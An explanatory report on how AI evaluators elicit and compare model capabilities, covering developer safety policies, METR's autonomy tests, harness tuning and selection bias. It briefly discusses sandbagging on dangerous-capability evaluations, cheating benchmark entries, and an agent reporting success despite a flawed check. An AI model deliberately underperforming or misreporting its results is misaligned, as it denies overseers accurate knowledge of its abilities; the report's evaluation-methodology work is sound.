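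The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025 had the most explicit requirement to test a model's best performance. It required evidence that, with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, "researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model". The researchers had to test versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide a capability. They also had to consider the harnesses, further training and expert prompting that such an attacker could use. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

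This rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. Later that month, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance. It described evaluations of dangerous capabilities as "inherently challenging".

The rule becomes harder to use as models approach a threshold, because nearly every result then falls inside the margin. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

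Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 and has no separate elicitation requirement. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish its reasoning in regular risk reports. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

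Anthropic would still need good elicitation to make a strong argument that a model lacks a capability, so its practice may not have changed much. But outsiders can no longer check its evaluations against a written elicitation standard in this policy. The policy is voluntary, and since January 2026 Anthropic has used a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations in California.

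#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) says that the company's evaluations should "measure the full extent of model capabilities". The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

For cybersecurity, one of the two ways to reach the Critical level is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and develop serious, previously unknown attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. Because this definition covers the model and its tools together, a low score in a minimal harness would be weak evidence that a model is below that level, unless the evaluator could show that better tools wouldn't help.

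OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The company says that it treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. It also says that it applies "appropriate safety margins", without giving a number, and that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

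OpenAI's routine tests use proxies for dangerous abilities, and according to the framework, a model can pass a proxy without having the real ability. A high score therefore calls for further tests. A low score on an easy proxy can help to clear a model if the elicitation was good.

The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, according to OpenAI (2026), but its wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation.

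#### The EU, METR and the UK AI Security Institute

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about elicitation than either company's current policy. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. They have to at least match the elicitation abilities of people likely to misuse the model, and the harness and tools they expect it to run with in ordinary use. A minimal harness alone would probably not meet this standard for a model that its developer sells as part of a full coding agent.

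METR published elicitation guidelines in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. Both are non-binding advice on method. METR wants evaluators to distinguish failures that reflect a model's real limits from spurious failures, which an ordinary amount of further work could fix.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies provisions on elicitation in the policies of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon), compared with twelve for accountability. The entry for Anthropic probably refers to the older policy.

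### How evaluators defend their results

#### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, published on July 9, 2026, treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but concluded that none was Critical in cybersecurity. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks, but in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves.

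A finding that a model can't do something depends heavily on elicitation. OpenAI partly addresses this by plotting performance against reasoning effort instead of reporting one score. If performance is still rising at the highest effort level, the test has probably not reached the model's maximum.

A flat curve is less informative, because reasoning effort is only one possible limit on a score. Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled the model's memory. The verdict on cyberattacks therefore also depends on how well the tools and harness in those tests suited the models.

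OpenAI reached a different conclusion about its next model, Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI needed further evaluations to settle the question, and on September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

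#### METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In late 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could greatly speed up AI research or survive independently of human control. METR used its own harness for long tasks and allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes.

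METR gave several reasons to think that this was not a serious underestimate:

- Extra tokens helped only modestly beyond 5 million per attempt.
- Codex, the developer's own harness, did much worse, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour. A simple harness with compaction also seemed to do worse.
- Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon only to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

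The comparison with other harnesses is the weakest of these. METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had refined its own harness far more than the one with compaction. It also suspected that Codex was designed for a different kind of work. The worse results from these two poorly suited harnesses are therefore little evidence that no harness could do much better.

OpenAI's assurance covers some of what METR could not test, since a developer knows best how to get good results from its own model. But METR did not verify it independently. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

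METR's best protection against a flawed harness was the large gap between the time horizon it measured and the level it was worried about. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was studying. The measured horizon would have to be more than seven times as long to reach 20 hours, and a fault in the harness seems unlikely to have hidden that much.

The margin was smaller for future models. METR's pessimistic forecast for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, so a horizon only 1.5 times as long would have reached 20 hours. This is less worrying than it sounds because the forecast already allowed for faster progress and for more advanced models inside OpenAI. Still, an elicitation gap that hardly matters for today's model can matter a good deal when the evaluator extrapolates from that model's results.

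METR also had reason to expect an error in the other direction, because AI agents rarely do as well in practical work as on benchmarks. It therefore treated its estimates as rough upper bounds on the models' real-world abilities. A score can be a lower bound on a model's best benchmark result and still overstate its practical ability. Evaluators need to consider both errors and can't assume they cancel.

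### Why even a well-elicited score can mislead

The best score an evaluator finds is only a lower bound, and it can become outdated after the model's release. To allow for this, Anthropic's 2025 policy required its researchers to forecast how much further training and elicitation might improve the model before the next full assessment. Six months of accumulated improvements were enough to trigger a new assessment. The policy also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic admitted that estimating these effects was very difficult. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a harder problem, because it can't withdraw the model if a later harness makes it dangerous.

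An evaluator can also tune too much. METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on every task as the best of all the agents it had tested. The result was about 10 hours, several times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR does not think anyone could build an agent that came close with one attempt per task, because the calculation uses the luckiest agent for each task, chosen after the results are known. It may also include some runs in which an agent cheated.

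How much effort to put into the harness should depend on who might misuse the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited its assessment to techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. The 2026 policy has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, and another for helping well-resourced teams develop new ones. Such a team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. An expensive custom harness realistically tests what that team could do, but it could greatly overstate what an individual would achieve with the same model.

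A model may also score poorly for reasons that no harness can correct. One is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on an evaluation. METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by reading the model's reasoning and found no sign of it, but described its evidence as weak. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding a way to elicit the model's real performance or by using a conservative upper bound on what it could have scored. The upper bound is again a safety margin, but score gaps between harnesses don't show how large it should be, because a model that is holding back may do so in all of them.

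## How do evaluators decide how much to tune for each model?

Most evaluators tune the harness within limits. The more changes they allow for each model, the harder it is to attribute a difference in score to the models alone. The table lists the usual choices from least to most tuning.

| Amount of tuning | Example | What readers can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Every model runs in the same version with the same settings | Models in one fixed harness |
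| Repair of faults | Adding a missing time limit to the shell | Models in one harness, if all of them run in the repaired version |
| General interface settings | Turning on compaction, or using a provider's own editing tool | Models as any customer could set them up |
| Choice from a fixed menu | Using the better of two general harnesses for each model | Models at their best within that menu, if each has tried everything on it |
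| Native harness | GPT in Codex, Claude in Claude Code | Complete products |
| Harness built for the benchmark | A program for solving one family of puzzle games | Complete systems, on that benchmark only |

Evaluators who want to rank models usually stop at repairs or general settings, but those testing for a dangerous capability may have to use options much further down the table.

### What evaluators allow

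Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, allows almost no tuning for individual models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts Terminal-Bench 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent, with the default prompts, no compaction and at most 500 steps. Settings can still differ between reasoning models, because each one runs at a temperature of 0.6 unless its developer recommends another value, and gets the longest output its developer permits.

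Artificial Analysis is stricter about features that belong to a provider's product. For GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, the company extracts the text itself instead of sending the files through each provider's document feature. Users can't see how those features work, and the company doesn't want differences between them to affect a comparison of models.

For its initial SWE-Bench Pro results, Scale Labs ran every model in SWE-agent with a 250-turn limit and no cost limit. Its later leaderboard also includes models run in mini-SWE-agent, so two results on it may come from different harnesses.

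SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking allows general repairs, as does the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2. CAIS reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its first large runs revealed faults in Harbor, the software that runs the tasks, and that it contributed fixes. Such repairs can matter more than the choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

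Epoch AI tunes a little more. It runs a simple loop for every model, but in February 2026 it added OpenAI's own versions of the shell and patch tools for newer OpenAI models, according to its SWE-bench page. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter involves a similar amount of tuning. The scores remain relevant to customers, who can use the same features, but a gap between two models may now come partly from their providers' tools.

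METR chooses from a few harnesses, usually ReAct or Triframe. At the time of its February 2026 comparison, it had not yet fully tested both harnesses with either model.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard includes native harnesses, and each row lists both the agent and the model. The benchmark's older instructions, *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, suggest using its own harness, Terminus, to evaluate a model rather than an agent.

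The full SWE-bench leaderboard is among the most permissive. It accepts arbitrary systems, including some that make several attempts and review them. A benchmark that accepts custom systems still needs rules. Terminal-Bench's maintainers require the same time limits for every entry, because an agent with more time may do better (Terminal-Bench (2025)). Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* also forbids giving an agent information about specific tasks. One entrant had stored encrypted solutions inside its program, and another had uploaded the grading tests along with its agent but said this was an accident.

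The maintainers now require logs for every run that passes, and an AI judge checks them. This should catch cheating, but it won't reveal harness faults that make runs fail.

### Telling a harness fault from a model fault

An evaluator has to read the logs of failed runs to decide whether a repair is justified. For example, when Kimi K3 left the image editor GIMP hanging in PI, both the model and the harness contributed to the failure. Kimi didn't tell GIMP to quit, and PI's shell had no default time limit.

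The log of such a run ends with a command and no result. The model received nothing after its mistake, so the log can't show whether it would have recovered. *Finding the Right Fit* therefore doesn't count the failure as evidence that Kimi can't recover. Kimi recovered in openJiuwen, which did have a time limit, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Kimi had already learned something about the editor from two earlier crashes there.

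The evaluator should also check what information the model had. PI lets a model set its own time limit, and GPT-6 Astra often did. If the tool's description explains this option and warns that there is no default limit, a failure to set one is more attributable to the model.

The best test is to restart the run several times from just before the hung command, with a time limit added. If the model usually corrects the command after seeing the timeout message, the original score understated its ability. If it keeps sending the same command, the problem is mainly the model.

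Another of Kimi's failures looks quite different in the log. The task was to build a simulated game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi made real repairs, but then compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no mismatch and reported success, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. The harness prompted Kimi to check its work again, but Kimi spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. Repairing the shell would not have helped, because every command had returned its result.

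Nobody can read thousands of logs this closely, so it helps to sort them first. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang et al.) separates runs that end abnormally from runs that end normally but leave nothing the grader can mark. Abnormal endings suggest problems with timeouts, tool calls or recovery, while an unusable answer suggests a problem with submission. If a run ends normally with a wrong answer, the evaluator should look at the model's planning and actions. This sorting only shows where to start reading, since Kimi's very low ClawMark scores in Codex came from runs that all ended normally.

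An evaluator's choice of which logs to read can also bias the repairs. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, it read the logs of tasks where they did much worse than its own harnesses. This finds faults efficiently, but only faults that hurt the commercial harnesses. Here the bias strengthens METR's conclusion, because the commercial harnesses showed no clear advantage even after repairs in their favour. An evaluator who found an advantage this way would also have to read the logs of tasks where the other harnesses did worse.

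### Why a repair should apply to every model

If evaluators repair a harness and test only one model in the repaired version, the comparison again includes the difference in quality between two harnesses, which a common harness was supposed to remove.

Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and hung commands cause ten of A's failures and four of B's. With a time limit on commands, each model would solve half of those tasks. If the evaluator adds the limit only for A, A leads 55 to 50. If both models get it, A leads 55 to 52. The hung commands hurt A more, but fixing them only for A exaggerates its lead.

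A repair can also create new problems. mini-SWE-agent stops each shell command after 30 seconds by default, and Artificial Analysis keeps this limit for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, so longer computations have to run in the background. The limit prevents hung commands from ending a run, but it favours models that already tend to run long commands in the background. Evaluators have to rerun the models to find out how the limit affects each one.

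Rerunning everything is expensive, so evaluators may want to repeat only the affected runs, which they should select by the fault and not by the score. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, rerunning all its failures and keeping the new passes would raise its expected score to 75% without any improvement in the model. Evaluators should also rerun hung runs that passed, which can happen when a command writes the right output before it hangs.

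Epoch AI's version history, for example, lists a major upgrade on February 12, 2026 that raised scores considerably. Epoch therefore re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph. On February 13, it corrected how it counted reasoning tokens for Google's models. It did not expect this to affect existing scores, because the correction didn't involve any model it had already evaluated.

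Evaluators also need a rule for failures that neither the model nor the harness caused. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request to a provider up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. *What Does a Harness Buy?* excludes runs lost to infrastructure faults from the total. *Finding the Right Fit* reran such tasks but counted replies cut off by provider errors as failures. The rule can change a score a lot. Dropping Kimi's 25 interrupted runs in PI, for example, would raise its Terminal-Bench score there from 11% to about 18%. But long runs are more likely to be interrupted and may involve harder tasks, so 18% could be too high.

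### The best of several scores is too high

Evaluators who try several harnesses for a model and report the highest score will overstate its performance, even if the harnesses are equally good. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in each of five harnesses, and the evaluator tests each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.163 standard errors above the true value, so the winner appears about 5.8 points too good. The bias grows with the number of harnesses:

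| Harnesses tried | Average overstatement, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |

In practice, all five harnesses would attempt the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller. Choosing the highest score adds bias only through luck that differs between the harnesses, and if the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all five scores rise together.

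Repeated runs give an idea of how large that luck is. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, rerunning an unchanged harness on 45 hard tasks typically changed the outcome of 13% of them. As in the earlier calculation for Qwen Code, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks is half of that, or 0.065. With 100 tasks, the bias from run-to-run luck is therefore about

$$1.163 \times \sqrt{0.065/100} \approx 0.030$$

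or 3 points. Four runs per harness would halve this. The bias will be larger than 3 points if the harnesses are equally good overall but suit different tasks, because the sample may happen to favour one of them. Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove that part.

An evaluator who tries five harnesses for one model and only one for another gives the first an advantage of several points. Trying five for both largely cancels the bias in the ranking, but both scores are still too high, which matters when the evaluator compares them with a fixed threshold.

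### How to tune without inflating the score

The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. For example, before any tuning, an evaluator with 300 tasks could set aside 100 for choosing the harness and leave the other 200 unused until the final test. Near-copies have to stay in the same set, as they did when *Harness-Bench* measured its held-out gain. Otherwise, the test would include tasks almost identical to those used for tuning.

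Each model then gets the same number of candidate harnesses, the same engineering time and the same token budget. The evaluator decides in advance how to pick the winning harness, for example by the average of three runs. The evaluator then freezes the harness version, prompt and settings for each model, and each model attempts the 200 test tasks a fixed number of times.

Testing once means reporting the score, whatever it is. If the evaluator changes the prompt after a disappointing score, the test tasks have become tuning tasks, and an unbiased result requires new ones. The evaluator can still fix an obvious fault and reuse the same tasks, provided they fix it for every model and rerun them all.

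This procedure makes the final score less precise. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points with 300 tasks and 3.5 with 200. That increase is small compared with the bias of 3 to 6 points that the procedure removes, but a benchmark with only 60 tasks can't easily give up precision.

An evaluator can choose a common harness in the same way, by holding out a model instead of tasks. Zhang and colleagues held out each of three models in turn, chose a harness using the other two, and checked how well it suited the held-out model. They chose OpenCode all three times. It was the best of the four harnesses for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7, and for Qwen3.6 it scored 2.7 points below Codex on a 100-point scale of fit. Three models are too few to show that OpenCode would suit other models.

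### Reporting two scores for each model

An evaluator can also avoid choosing between a common harness and a tuned one by reporting both. In dual reporting, every model has one score in the common harness and another in its developer's own. These are two models' scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard:

| | Terminus 2 (common) | Developer's own harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | 5.2 points |
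| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 2.7 points |

Fable leads in Terminus 2 and GPT-5.5 leads in the native harnesses, but each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither lead means much. Users of GPT-5.5 should still probably expect better results in Codex than in Terminus 2, while Fable's gain from its native harness is within the combined margin of error.

Comparing two scores shows what a native harness adds only if both come from the same tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes a Coding Agent Index, which compares agents, models and settings on software engineering (Artificial Analysis). Keeping it separate from the main index prevents readers from mixing the two kinds of score. But the indexes cover different tasks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the harness's effect.

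Dual reporting roughly doubles the cost of a test. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for their comparison on 54 benchmarks. Harbor-Index, with 82 tasks, is much cheaper to run, but a score of 25% on it has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

### Two models in two harnesses

If GPT-5.5 gains more in Codex than Fable gains in Claude Code, dual reporting doesn't show whether Codex is the better harness in general or suits its model particularly well. To find out, evaluators have to run both models in both harnesses.

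Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 3×3 grid of models and harnesses described earlier, recommend this 2×2 design as the minimum. The tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules stay fixed. The harnesses should differ in something likely to matter, such as how they handle a long history or report errors.

Four of the scores in *What Does a Harness Buy?* form such a design. They come from the same 445 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek's scores are averages of two runs:

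| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek's lead | 2.5 points | 13.5 points |

DeepSeek leads in both harnesses, but its lead is 11 points larger in OpenCode. Combining the published uncertainties gives a 90% interval of roughly 8 to 14 points for that difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An evaluator who saw only the OpenCode scores would have concluded that DeepSeek was far better at these tasks.

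A possible reason is that some of Qwen's replies in the logs reached the limit on output length, and OpenCode doesn't let a model continue a cut-off reply. An evaluator might reasonably treat this as a fault, add a way to continue, and rerun both models.

Small versions of this design can easily give misleading results. According to the same study, a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference four times in five. Measuring how the gap between two models changes across harnesses involves four noisy scores instead of two, so it takes about twice as many tasks to get the same precision. Evaluators also need to run each combination repeatedly to tell an interaction from ordinary variation between runs.

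The cost depends mostly on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on the 1,800 runs in their three-by-three grid, so four of its nine combinations would have cost about $100. Harder tasks can cost much more. Claude Opus 5 in PI cost $20 per run on Terminal-Bench 4, and at that price, running 63 tasks twice in each of the four combinations would cost about $10,000.

### The harness card

Zhang and colleagues also want every benchmark result to come with a harness card, a structured list of how the harness was set up. The card has seven parts. The right-hand column describes the fullest harness in their own grid:

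| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, its limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | The tools, their definitions and their error messages | Task-relevant tools, short definitions, structured errors |
| Context | Maximum length, compression, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of five relevant ones |
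| Scheduling | The loop, retries, stopping and recovery | Up to three attempts, return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | What the harness records | Full logs and the last ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the output and the agent's actions | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

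Filling in a card takes little time for a small public harness. A closed product is harder to document, but an evaluator can at least give its version and settings. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, for instance, lists the Claude Code releases used.

The minimum fields omit the standing prompt, the harness's version number and the model's reasoning effort, all of which can change a score. They also omit the history of tuning. Even if readers know that a harness retries failed calls, they can't estimate selection bias without knowing how many other harnesses the evaluator tried, and on which tasks. A useful card would add the missing fields.

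Disclosing the harnesses doesn't by itself make two scores comparable. Two cards may show that one harness compacts the history and the other doesn't, but not how many points that difference added to or took from each model's score. To find out, someone has to run the models in both harnesses.

### Does equal effort treat models equally?

Critics of equal tuning can object that the same effort achieves more for some models than for others. Two weeks of work will achieve more if the developer publishes its tool formats, recommends settings and answers the evaluator's questions. But for gpt-oss-20b, an outsider had to rebuild undisclosed tools before matching OpenAI's published score.

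Brand and Denain observed that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others, so a model may need little tuning in a harness its developer has already optimised it for. Even a general harness may have been written for one company's model. METR originally developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, though it considers the harness suited to reasoning models in general.

The objection is sound, and no definition of equal effort fully answers it. How much it matters depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a product will benefit from the developer's documentation and support, so the score should reflect them. A safety evaluator should accept all the help available, because the aim is to find out what the model can do.

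Evaluators who are ranking models can reduce the advantage by using only public documentation. They could instead invite every developer to submit one configuration tuned on the same practice tasks, then run the configurations themselves on hidden tasks. Large companies could still assign more engineers to this than small ones, and the developer of an open model may not respond. Evaluators should therefore record on the harness card which developers advised them and what they changed based on that advice.
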